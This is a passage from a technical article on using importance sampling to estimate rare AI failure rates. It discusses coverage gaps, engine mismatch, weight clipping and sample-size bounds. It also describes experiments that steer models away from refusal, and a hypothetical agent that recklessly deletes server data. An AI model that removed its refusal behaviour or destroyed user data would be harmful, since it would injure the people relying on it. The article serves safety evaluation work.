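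More recently, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) studied how to choose the logging policy in advance. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, they simulate a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that picks evenly among the ten best. Logging only the ten that look best according to noisy estimates gives as accurate a result from 1,000 observations as uniform logging does from 100,000. But the narrow log omits 9,990 items, which may include some of the target's ten because the estimates are noisy. Douglas and colleagues find that uniform logging has the smallest worst-case error when nothing is known about the target or the rewards.

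### Runs missing from the log

Even if q covers every failure, the log may be missing some of the runs q produced. A run may crash the test software, a content filter may remove its output, or someone may delete refusals to save space. Let K be the set of runs that remain in the log. If the estimator divides by the number of all runs, its expected value is p(F ∩ K). If it divides by the number of logged runs, it converges to p(F ∩ K)/q(K).

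In the original server example, the reckless agent deletes data by route A in 8% of runs and by route B in 12%, and each failure has a weight of 5×10⁻⁴. Suppose half of the route B deletions also destroy the log. The estimate is then too low. It converges to 0.14 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 7×10⁻⁵ if the evaluator counts all runs, and to 7.4×10⁻⁵ if the evaluator counts only runs whose logs survive.

Suppose the log is complete except for refusals, which make up 30% of runs and never lead to failure. Counting only the remaining runs raises the estimated failure rate from the true 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴/0.7 ≈ 1.4×10⁻⁴. Restarting every crashed run until one finishes has the same effect as leaving crashed runs out of the count.

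As with runs that reach a step cap, an evaluator can fix this by counting every run and keeping its running weight. Treating all crashed runs as failures and including their weights then gives an upper bound on the failure rate. In the crash example, this adds 0.06 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 3×10⁻⁵ and brings the estimate back to 10⁻⁴. If 1% of the harmless runs also crash, with an average weight of about 1.25, they add another 0.01 and raise the bound to about a hundred times the true rate.

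Evaluations can also leave out whole prompts. Kim and colleagues report results only for combinations of model and problem type with enough observed failures to support an estimate. When comparing methods, Angell and colleagues leave out prompts for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. Both choices are reasonable for testing an estimator, but averaging over only the remaining cases would overstate how often the models fail in general.

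### Missing or mismatched probabilities

An action ratio needs the probability of each sampled token under both p and q. If the log contains only text, an evaluator can feed the text back through the sampling model to recompute q. Call the result q̃. With full coverage, the expected estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\frac{p(\tau)}{\tilde q(\tau)}\mathbf{1}_F(\tau)\Big]=\sum_{\tau\in F}p(\tau)\,\frac{q(\tau)}{\tilde q(\tau)},$$

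so each failure counts at q/q̃ times its true probability.

The two values can differ even when the model has not changed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The problem shows up in reinforcement learning because developers usually sample answers with a fast inference engine and compute updates with a separate training engine.

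*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two such engines running the same models. Most log-probabilities nearly agree, but the largest gaps are close to 1.0, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one answer from the open model Qwen3-8B, the inference engine continued a sentence with "that", while the training engine gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break. Even a single engine can return different log-probabilities when the number of requests it processes at once changes.

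Small gaps add up over a run. On Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports an average absolute gap in log-probability of 0.0122 per token with BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, and 0.0016 with FP16, which rounds more finely. For a run of 1,000 tokens, these averages imply:

| Format | Typical error in the weight if gaps are independent | Error if all gaps have the same sign |
|---|---|---|
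| BF16 | Factor of 1.5 or more | Factor of about 200,000 |
| FP16 | Factor of 1.05 or more | Factor of about 5 |

The gaps are probably not independent with mean zero. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a rare token is more likely to appear in a sample if rounding in the inference engine has raised its probability. The recomputed probability then tends to be too low, which pushes q/q̃ above one and makes the failure estimate too high.

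Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why rare tokens suffer most. If π is a token's probability in the training engine and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for it, the ratio of training to inference probability is

$$k=\pi+(1-\pi)e^{\varepsilon}.$$

When e^ε = 3, the ratio is only 1.2 for a token with π = 0.9 but 2.98 for one with π = 0.01. Their measurements show that the spread of ε hardly depends on the token's probability. A failure that consists of several unlikely tokens is therefore exposed to nearly the full discrepancy at each one.

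The discrepancies are largest in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components, called experts, for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make the two engines choose different experts. In one such trained model, Yu and colleagues found that e^ε averaged 7.07 while its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens dominated the second average.

Recording q during sampling avoids this error, and Yu and colleagues require it for their method. The log should contain log-probabilities, because FP16 rounds a probability of 10⁻⁹ to zero. Developers can also make the two engines' probabilities agree. DeepSeek records which experts were chosen during sampling and uses the same ones in training. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes low-level routines that give identical probabilities for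 every token in both engines.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that developers optimise a model in the training engine but deploy it in the inference engine. An evaluator who computes the target probability p in the training engine therefore gets the failure rate of a slightly different agent from the one customers use. Decoding settings also have to match. Qi and colleagues switched off nucleus sampling and set the temperature to 1 before comparing the engines.

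### New prompts, users and environments

If the target distribution includes prompts that q never draws, failures on those prompts are uncovered. Changing only a prompt's wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5×10⁻¹² to 1.5×10⁻³ in the worst rewrite. Logs of the original wording would provide almost no information about the risk from the new one.

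Failures can also cluster on a few prompts. Kim and colleagues vary the names and numbers in a problem about juggling balls. About 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occur when the fraction of blue balls is 2/7. A log without prompts that use this fraction would omit most of the failures. Kim and colleagues mix some of the original prompt distribution into q to guard against such gaps.

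A new user population is harder to handle because nobody knows its prompt distribution. Angell and colleagues use estimates on some prompts to predict the worst failure rate among unseen ones, and the predictions fit well. But they made both sets by randomly splitting one collection of prompts, so the test doesn't show that the method works for users whose prompts follow a different distribution.

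In a conversation, users also respond to the agent, and their replies belong to the run. For this case Angell and colleagues propose a formula that they have not yet tested. With cₜ for the user's messages and aₜ for the agent's answers, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(a_t\mid c_{1:t},a_{<t})}{q(a_t\mid c_{1:t},a_{<t})}\;\mathbf{1}_F\right].$$

The first user message comes from a dataset, each answer comes from q, and a simulator writes each later user message. The formula has no ratio for the user because the same simulator responds to both versions of the agent, so it gives the failure rate with simulated users. To give the rate with real users, it would also need to multiply, for each simulated reply, by the probability that a real user would send that reply divided by the probability that the simulator would.

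These factors can be large. Suppose the agent asks for permission before it deletes anything, and real users approve 30% of the time but the simulator only 3%. The estimated rate of a failure that needs one approval is then ten times too low, and the estimate for one that needs two is a hundred times too low. If the simulator never approves, failures that need approval are uncovered.

Changes to tools cause the same problem. If the target agent has a payment tool that the logged agent lacked, every payment is uncovered. If a website has changed since the evaluator logged the runs, its new text may have had probability zero before, and the environment ratios no longer cancel. To estimate failures that occur after the agent meets the change, the evaluator needs new runs in the changed environment or a model of both environments good enough to supply the missing ratios.

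### Clipping weights

Because a few large weights can dominate an average, many methods cap them. If no run's weight may exceed C, the expected estimate falls by

$$\sum_{\tau\in F}\max\big(p(\tau)-C\,q(\tau),\,0\big).$$

Suppose the reckless server agent takes route A in 8% of runs but route B only once in a million. A route B failure then has a weight of 60. Capping weights at 10 reduces route B's contribution from 6×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, so the estimate converges to 5×10⁻⁵, half the true rate. Qi and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that sets any weight above the cap to zero. Under that rule, route B contributes nothing to the estimate, just as if the reckless agent never took it.

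Capping can be worthwhile in training. Yu and colleagues limit each token's ratio to 1 + λ(1 − π), where λ is a constant, so the limit is tighter for tokens with high probability. They prove that this bounds the variance but adds a bias that depends on how much the cap removes. In training, much of what the cap removes is numerical disagreement between engines, but in a failure estimate it can remove real failures that q rarely produces.

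Rules for small ratios are even less suitable, because successful amplification produces small ratios. Yu and colleagues describe IcePop, a training method that sets a token's ratio to zero when it falls outside a fixed interval. An evaluator who did this with a lower limit of 0.5 would discard every deletion in the original server example, where the ratios along the two routes range from 0.01 to 0.05. Raising small weights to a minimum would instead make the estimate too high. A floor of 0.1 on each run's weight would turn the estimate of 10⁻⁴ into 0.02.

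Training methods often weight each token only by its own ratio, ignoring those of earlier tokens. As Yu and colleagues note, this corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of reaching that point. If an evaluator weighted route B in the original example only by its last ratio, 0.01, the route's contribution would be 0.12 × 0.01 = 1.2×10⁻³, which is 20 times too large.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

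Evaluators can also *self-normalise*, which means dividing the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights instead of by the number of runs:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}_F(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p(F\cap G)}{p(G)}.$$

G is again the set of runs that q can produce, so the limit is the failure rate among only those runs. The method cancels any constant error in the weights, but it still omits failures that q cannot produce. If the reckless agent never starts a rebuild, the ordinary estimate converges to 4×10⁻⁵ and the self-normalised one to 4×10⁻⁵/0.98 ≈ 4.1×10⁻⁵, while the true rate is 10⁻⁴.

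Self-normalising can also introduce an error. When q is ideal and produces only failures, ordinary weighting gives the exact failure rate, but self-normalising gives 100% because every logged run is a failure. So q has to cover harmless runs as well as F. Sachdeva and colleagues likewise list full support as a requirement for self-normalised estimates.

The rescaled weights add up to one whether or not any mass is missing. An evaluator who saves only the rescaled weights loses the raw average, which would have been 0.98 in the rebuild example.

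## Why correct weights can still miss failures in an affordable sample

If an evaluator avoids all of these problems, the estimate is right on average over all the logs that might have been collected. But the evaluator has only one log, and if most of that average comes from rare runs with huge weights, the estimate from a single log is usually too low.

### A route taken once in a million runs

Suppose the reckless server agent takes route A in 20% of runs and route B once in a million. As in the earlier examples with these rates, a route A failure has weight 2×10⁻⁴ and a route B failure has weight 60. The expected estimate is 0.2 × 2×10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ × 60 = 10⁻⁴, which is the true failure rate.

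Suppose the failure rate is estimated from batches of 1,000 runs. In 999 batches out of 1,000, route B never occurs. Each of these batches contains about 200 route A failures and gives an estimate of about 4×10⁻⁵. In the remaining batch, a single route B failure adds 60/1,000, so the estimate is about 0.06, or 600 times too high. The average over all batches is 0.999 × 4×10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 0.06 ≈ 10⁻⁴, but no batch gives an estimate near that value.

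The usual batch looks reliable because it has plenty of failures, all with the same weight, and the standard error computed from it is about 6% of the estimate. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyses this situation for sums of many independent terms. It shows that when q is poorly chosen and the sample is too small, the sample either contains no failures or accurately estimates the probability of a smaller event inside F. Here the smaller event is deletion by route A.

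Even a million runs would not be enough, because they would produce only one route B failure on average. The estimate would be about 4×10⁻⁵ with probability 37%, about 10⁻⁴ with probability 37%, and 1.6×10⁻⁴ or more otherwise. Direct counting with a million runs has a relative standard error of only 10%. The variance of one run's contribution to the reweighted estimate is about 10⁻⁶ × 60² = 0.0036, which is 36 times the 10⁻⁴ of direct counting, so reweighting needs 36 million runs to match the precision of a million direct runs.

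This problem is well known in the study of rare events. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed cases where a rare event can happen in more than one way and a standard method builds q around the most likely one. The resulting estimators can have higher variance than direct counting, or even infinite variance. Glasserman and Wang's alternative estimators also include the less likely ways.

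Training a model to fail more often can itself create thin coverage. Yang and colleagues explain that optimisation can favour failures that are easy to find and make others less probable, including some that have never appeared in a training batch. In the example, q takes route B one-sixtieth as often as the original agent, which could happen if training rewarded only the use of old scripts. Reichherzer and colleagues report large misses from reweighting when failures take several forms and amplification does not reproduce them all.

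### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let r = q(F) be the failure rate under q, and let p_F and q_F be the two laws restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2(p_F\,\|\,q_F)}{r}\right],\qquad \chi^2(p_F\,\|\,q_F)=\mathbb{E}_{q_F}\!\left[\Big(\frac{p_F}{q_F}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

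The first term in the brackets is *event scarcity*, which shrinks as failures become more common under q. The second is *weight dispersion*, which is zero if all failures have the same weight.

| Sampling law | q(route A) | q(route B) | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 4×10⁻⁵ | 6×10⁻⁵ | 9,999 | 0 | 1 million |
| Both routes amplified | 0.08 | 0.12 | 4 | 0 | 400 |
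| Route B under-covered | 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 360,000 | 36 million |

The last two laws produce failures equally often, so counting failures cannot distinguish them. Only the dispersion differs, and it is hard to measure. A failing run τ contributes q(τ)w(τ)² = p(τ)²/q(τ) to the average squared weight, so if the run becomes 100 times less likely under q, its contribution becomes 100 times larger. Reducing route B's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ would raise the dispersion to 36 million, but it would also raise the share of 1,000-run batches with a measured dispersion of exactly zero from 99.9% to 99.999%.

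Yang and colleagues therefore train q with a penalty based on the KL divergence of q_F from p_F, which can be estimated much more accurately from a typical batch from q. In a toy example, most batches severely underestimated χ² but came close to the true value of this divergence. The drawback is that the divergence barely changes when a route is missing. In the server example, it is 0.92 when route B has probability 10⁻⁶ and stays at 0.92 as that probability goes to zero. Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty cannot recover failures that the rest of the training objective misses.

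### A finite Novikov expectation and a huge second moment

Novikov's condition gives no protection against this kind of variance. Take a continuous path with a constant discrepancy of θ = 1 up to time T = 20. Novikov's expectation is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It is finite, so the weight L = exp(W_T − 10) has expected value one. But its second moment is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_T^2]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{2W_T-20}\big]=e^{40-20}=e^{20}\approx4.9\times10^8.$$

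The median weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5×10⁻⁵. Half of the expected weight comes from paths with W_T above 20, which occur about once in 260,000 paths drawn from q. Half of samples of 1,000 paths contain no weight above about 74, and paths with weights up to that level contribute only 10% of the expected weight. Estimating the average weight with a standard error of 10% would take about 5×10¹⁰ paths.

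The accuracy of a failure estimate depends on how the weights vary among failing runs, so a large second moment over all runs does not by itself ruin the estimate. In the earlier Brownian example, where a path fails if it ends above 4, the second moment of the weight is e¹⁶, or about nine million. Yet about 450 runs were enough, because no failing path has a weight above e⁻⁸. The huge weights all belong to paths that end low and do not fail.

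### Longer runs

Suppose each step of a run is either a hit or a miss, and a hit has probability 0.6 under p and 0.5 under q. A hit then multiplies the weight by 1.2, and a miss multiplies it by 0.8. Runs drawn from q typically have about as many hits as misses, so their weight is multiplied by about 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 every two steps. But the mean square of each ratio under q is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04, so the second moment of the weight grows by 4% per step.

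| Steps | Typical weight under q | KL divergence of p from q | Second moment of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 51 |
| 500 | 4×10⁻⁵ | 10.1 | 3×10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 20.1 | 10¹⁷ |

The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. After 500 steps, about half of the expected weight comes from runs with at least 300 hits, which occur about once in 220,000 runs sampled from q.

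Researchers in off-policy evaluation call this growth the *curse of horizon*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the logarithm of the weight is a sum over steps, so under mild conditions it is approximately normal, and the variance of the weight can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the survey's example, the variance is 2.8 after 4 steps, 7.3×10⁴ after 32 and 5.8×10⁹ after 64. Yet estimates from 100,000 simulated episodes gave a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32, because the episodes that make the true variance 80,000 times larger at 64 steps were too rare to appear in the sample.

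Importance sampling can fail over long runs even when the logged actions mostly follow the target policy. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tests several estimators on simulated robots that act for 1,000 steps, using logs in which 90% of the actions come from the target policy and 10% are random. Importance sampling and its variants gave unreliable results. This may be because a log is very unlikely to match the target at every step. If the target always takes one particular action and the logging policy takes it 90% of the time, the chance of a match over all 1,000 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁻⁴⁶.

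Squared weights can exceed the largest number a computer can store. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), variance calculations overflowed, and replacing the overflowed values led to misleading results. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids the overflow but does not reduce the variance.

A guarantee about the limit of infinitely many runs doesn't show how a finite sample can miss failures. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes this point about its own bound on the sample size, which contains a constant raised to the power of the number of steps.

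### How many runs are enough

A run that is typical under p has a log-weight near its average under p, which is the KL divergence of p from q. Its weight is then about e^KL, so it is about e^KL times rarer under q than under p. This suggests that a sample from q has to contain about e^KL runs before it includes the runs that p usually produces. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a precise version. Write D for the divergence and w̄ for the average weight in a sample of N runs. For any t ≥ 0 and any δ between 0 and 1,

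$$N=e^{D+t}:\quad \mathbb{E}_q|\bar w-1|\le e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{p(\log w>D+t/2)},$$

$$N=e^{D-t}:\quad q(\bar w\ge1-\delta)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{p(\log w\le D-t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

The first bound also holds, up to a constant factor, for the weighted average of any function with a finite mean square under p. The theorem assumes coverage, but it determines the sample size only if the log-weight is also concentrated, meaning that it is rarely far from D under p. The bounds are small only if t is well above the spread of the log-weight around D.

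In the 500-step example, D is 10.1, which gives a sample size of about 24,000. But the log-weight has a standard deviation of 4.4 under p, and a change of one standard deviation down or up gives a sample size of about 280 or 2 million. A sample of 24,000 is too small, because runs with 295 or more hits carry 69% of the expected weight and nearly half of all samples of that size contain no such run.

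Choosing the sample size by variance gives a much larger number, about 3×10⁸, because the second moment depends on runs that hardly affect the average. About half of the second moment comes from runs with at least 346 hits, which carry only 0.001% of the expected weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude from a similar example that choosing by variance can lead to unnecessarily large samples.

For a constant discrepancy θ in continuous time, D is ½θ²T, so e^D equals Novikov's expectation. This expectation, which is 22,000 in the example with T = 20, is therefore a rough guide to the number of runs needed, although Novikov's condition requires only that it be finite. The two quantities can differ when the discrepancy depends on the path. With θ = W and T = 2, Novikov's expectation is infinite, but D is 6.2 and e^D is only about 490.

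To estimate a rare failure rate, an evaluator needs the error to be small relative to the rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then that of p_F from q, because the sample only has to include the failures that p produces. The exponential of this divergence is 1/μ for direct counting, or 10,000 in the server example, and 5 with both routes amplified. Failures begin to appear at these sample sizes, but reaching a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about a hundred times as many runs.

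The theorem's second condition is essential here. If q takes route B once in a million runs, the divergence of p_F from q is 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log(0.6/10⁻⁶) ≈ 8.3, and its exponential is about 3,900. But a sample of 3,900 runs has only a 0.4% chance of including route B. The log-ratio is 0.7 for 40% of the target's failures and 13.3 for the other 60%, so it is never close to its average of 8.3.

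Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give a criterion that does not depend on concentration. They consider a sequence of problems in which the failure may become rarer and the runs longer, and show that the ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to one if and only if

$$\frac{w(\tau)}{\mu N}\to0\quad\text{in probability, for failures }\tau\text{ drawn from }p_F.$$

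For route B, w/μ is 60/10⁻⁴ = 600,000, so N has to be well above 600,000. Beh and colleagues prove that r is at least e^(−D_F), where D_F is the divergence of p_F from q. A small divergence therefore guarantees that failures are common under q. But an estimate can be poor even when failures are common, as in the batches with 200 route A failures.

Hartmann and Richter (2021) show in *Nonasymptotic bounds for suboptimal importance sampling* that the variance of one run's contribution, divided by μ², is at least e^(D_F) − 1, where D_F is the same divergence. A large divergence therefore means a large variance. The variance can also be far above this bound. For the under-covered route, the bound is about 3,900 and the true value is 360,000.

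### When the variance overstates the problem

The effect of missing an under-covered route depends on its share of the failures. Suppose route B had a probability of only 4×10⁻⁸ under p and 10⁻¹² under q. Its weight would be 40,000, and the variance would be 40 times that of direct counting, about as bad as before. Almost every batch would miss route B, but that route would account for only 0.1% of the failure rate.

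*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports the same effect in one of Glasserman and Wang's examples, where the rare event is an average of independent terms above 1.5 or below −1.5. An estimator that neglects the lower side has an exploding variance, yet in practice it performed about as well as one that includes both sides. Each extra term reduces the probability of the upper side by a factor of about e^0.29 and that of the lower side by about e^0.70. With 30 terms, the lower side accounts for roughly four in a million occurrences of the event.

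A good q can give an estimate with infinite variance. Beh and colleagues consider a normally distributed outcome that fails above a high threshold, and let q be the normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the failing outcomes. This q is so narrow that outcomes far beyond the threshold have enormous weights, which makes the estimate's variance infinite. But those outcomes are a negligible share of the failures, and D_F approaches only 0.42 as the threshold rises. The number of runs needed for a rough estimate therefore stops growing, although Beh and colleagues suspect that additional runs improve the estimate slowly. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate.

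None of this helps an evaluator who sees only route A, because they cannot tell from the log whether the unseen routes make up 0.1% of the failures or 60%.

### Weights between real agents

Two language-model agents can differ far more over a run than in the examples above. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Individual actions looked similar, with the original model giving the trained model's actions an average negative log-probability of 12.2, compared with 10.25 for its own. But over a successful run by the trained model, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities grew to about 228.

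By the theorem for rare events, estimating the trained agent's success rate from the original agent's logs would take at least around e²²⁸ (10⁹⁹) runs. The ratio includes the probability of the model's written reasoning as well as its commands, so the weights are still extreme when two agents issue the same commands but word their reasoning differently.

The figure of 228 may be inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues also report a log-ratio of about 26 for the original model's own successful runs. Weights cannot average more than one, so successes with weights around e²⁶ could make up at most 5×10⁻¹² of that model's runs, too few for anyone to have observed one. The calculation therefore probably did not use the same probabilities as the sampling, perhaps because of decoding settings. Even if 228 is several times too large, reweighting would still be hopeless.

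### Shortening the product

One remedy is to leave out ratios that the estimate does not need. If a run has irreversibly failed by step 20, the evaluator can weight it by only the first 20 ratios. With coverage, the weight is a martingale, so dropping the later ratios does not change the expected estimate. In the 500-step example, dropping them reduces the second moment by a factor of 1.04⁴⁸⁰, or about 1.5×10⁸. Step-wise importance sampling similarly weights each reward by only the ratios up to the step where it arrives. Leaving out ratios does not help if the failure comes late or if the evaluator can judge only the finished run.

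The evaluator can also alter the agent for only part of the run. When Angell and colleagues switch from the steered model to the target model partway through an answer, every later token has a ratio of one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) instead lets q depend on the current state of the system. One test uses a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes and fails if the pendulum falls to either side. The fitted q pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans, so sampling from q finds failures on both sides. The method fits q by reducing its divergence from an approximation of p_F, the same divergence that determines the sample size.

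*Marginal importance sampling* removes the product. It weights each state and action by how often the target visits that pair, divided by how often the logged runs do. If the 500 steps are independent and a run fails when its last step is a hit, only that step's ratio, 1.2, matters. Li and colleagues use this method and require the logs to cover every pair the target can visit. They caution that the weights are still large for pairs that the target visits often but the logs rarely include.

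The method depends on a state that contains everything that affects what happens next. A lunar lander's position and velocity may be enough, but a language model's next action can depend on any part of its transcript. If the state is the whole transcript, only one sequence of actions and responses leads to it, so the visitation ratio is still the full product. A shorter description, such as the current contents of the server, makes the ratios smaller but biases the estimate if the agent's later behaviour depends on what it leaves out. According to the economics survey, the best achievable variance without such a state generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

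*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids ratios by training a model of the environment on logged runs and letting the target agent act inside it. This replaces weight variance with simulator error. The method does not make failures more common, so the evaluator would need as many simulated runs as direct counting needs real ones.

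## What experiments on language models have found

Experimenters can check whether a reweighted estimate misses failures by comparing it with a reference value that does not depend on q and is precise enough to separate the true rate from a fraction of it. In the server example, an estimate that misses route B includes only 40% of the failure rate. Experimenters can distinguish that from the full rate once they have directly counted about a dozen failures.

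Work on rare outputs of language models began with random inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton (2025) with formalising the problem. They estimated how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most probable next token, using a q that produced such inputs more often. The main later studies fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling of the model's tokens leads to a failure.

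### Steered models and direct counts

Angell and colleagues built their sampling law by steering the target model. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged its internal activations over each set, and took the difference as a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. Three settings control the result: how much of the direction to remove, how much of the target model's own probabilities to mix in at each token, and how many tokens to generate before switching to the target model. Angell and colleagues chose one combination for each model using 10% of the 313 requests in their test, then applied it to all of them.

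The study tested five open models with safety training. For each request, it compared a reweighted estimate from 1,000 answers drawn from the proposal distribution q with a direct count from 10,000 answers. A smaller model judged which answers were harmful. The estimates generally agreed with the counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For rates near 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough.

A second experiment tested two of the models for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

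These counts are a weaker check for missing failures at lower failure rates. At a rate of 10⁻², 10,000 answers contain about 100 harmful ones, so an estimate that missed 60% of them would stand out. At 10⁻³ there are about ten, and the 95% interval runs from 4.8×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻³, which barely excludes the 4×10⁻⁴ that such an estimate would give. At 10⁻⁴ a typical count is one, which is compatible with any rate from about 2.5×10⁻⁶ to 5.6×10⁻⁴, so we can't tell from the count whether an estimate has lost more than half of the failures. Reweighting saves the most samples at these low rates, where the check is weakest.

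The comparison leaves out requests with a direct count of zero. Almost all requests remain for Llama-3.2-1B, but only 17.9%, or about 56, remain for Olmo-3-7B. Including the excluded requests would not have helped to find missing mass, because a count of zero can show that an estimate is too high but never that it is too low.

The exclusion also distorts the comparison for the rarest failures that remain. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, it stays in the comparison with a measured rate of at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the true rate. A correct estimate then looks too low, which makes it hard to distinguish from a real underestimate.

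Some of the reported estimates are far too small to check by counting. One request had an estimate of 5×10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B, but one rewording raised the Qwen2.5-7B estimate to 0.14. The original wording may be that much safer, or the steered model may rarely write the harmful answers that the target model would give. Angell and colleagues sampled directly from rewordings with high estimates and found harmful answers sooner, as predicted. That supports the high estimates, but it doesn't show whether missing mass made other estimates too low.

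### Events with precise reference probabilities

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of small counts by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. In most of their tests, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. For a token v and a text y of L tokens drawn from the original model, they compute

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p(v\mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v\text{ has not yet appeared}\}.$$

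The average of this sum over texts is exactly the probability that v appears. Every text contributes, even if v never occurs in it. For example, if v has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions in a text, that text contributes 5×10⁻⁹. With about a million texts, the relative standard error for an event of probability 4×10⁻⁹ was 0.74%. Direct counting would need about 10¹¹ texts to reach a relative standard error of 10% for an event of probability 10⁻⁹.

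These references are independent of q, so they can reveal routes to which q gives too little probability. They could still miss a route that is very rare under p. Suppose a token has a 50% chance of appearing after an opening that occurs in one in ten million texts sampled from p. That route adds 5×10⁻⁸ to the token's probability, but a million texts have only about a 10% chance of including the opening.

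Yang and colleagues make q by adding a small set of trainable weights to the model and training them for 300 steps. Training rewards a higher probability for the wanted token and penalises divergence from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, q concentrated on a few ways of producing the token and the estimates were far too low, but the token stayed rare if the penalty was too strong. They therefore adjust the penalty during training according to how unevenly the observed importance weights are spread.

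Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. They counted how many samples a method needed for 95% of its repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. For 50-token texts and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, reweighting needed about 1,100 samples on average and direct counting about 92 million. With the training of q included, the average gain on GPT-2 in this probability range was more than 800-fold at all three text lengths. Reweighting needed fewer samples than direct counting for 230 of the 235 token events compared.

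Accuracy to within a factor of ten is a loose standard for detecting lost probability. An estimator that always lost 60% of the probability would give 0.4 times the true value, which meets that standard. It would also meet the strictest standard in the averaged plots, a factor of about 3.2. The reference values are precise enough to reveal such a loss, but the headline gains don't rule it out.

Relative mean squared error, a more common measure of accuracy, can favor estimators that miss probability mass. For a token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates scattered widely and mostly fell below the true value, yet this token showed the largest improvement over direct counting by this measure. An estimate that is too low can never have a relative squared error above one, while direct counting with N samples has an expected error of about 1/(Nμ), where μ is the true probability. With 128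 samples and μ = 10⁻¹⁰, that is about 78 million, so an estimator that always returned zero would appear about 78 million times better than counting. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error as a ratio and treat an estimate of zero as having infinite error.

Reweighting saved fewer samples when an event could happen in several ways. In one set of tests, three given words had to appear within ten tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order. Reweighting reduced the number of samples 2,090-fold for the rarest fixed-order event, which had probability 1.25×10⁻⁶, and 196-fold for the rarest any-order event, which had probability 3.7×10⁻⁶. After counting training, the gains were 35-fold and 11-fold. Part of the difference arises because the any-order event is somewhat more common, but q also has to cover six possible orders instead of one.

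Another test more closely resembles the case where q has lost one route to a failure. Yang and colleagues trained q to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability that either "connect" or another word would appear. The error grew as they added alternatives that q had not learned to produce. The weights observed during training need not reveal such a gap. Yang and colleagues write that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

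### A Markov chain that never reached the event

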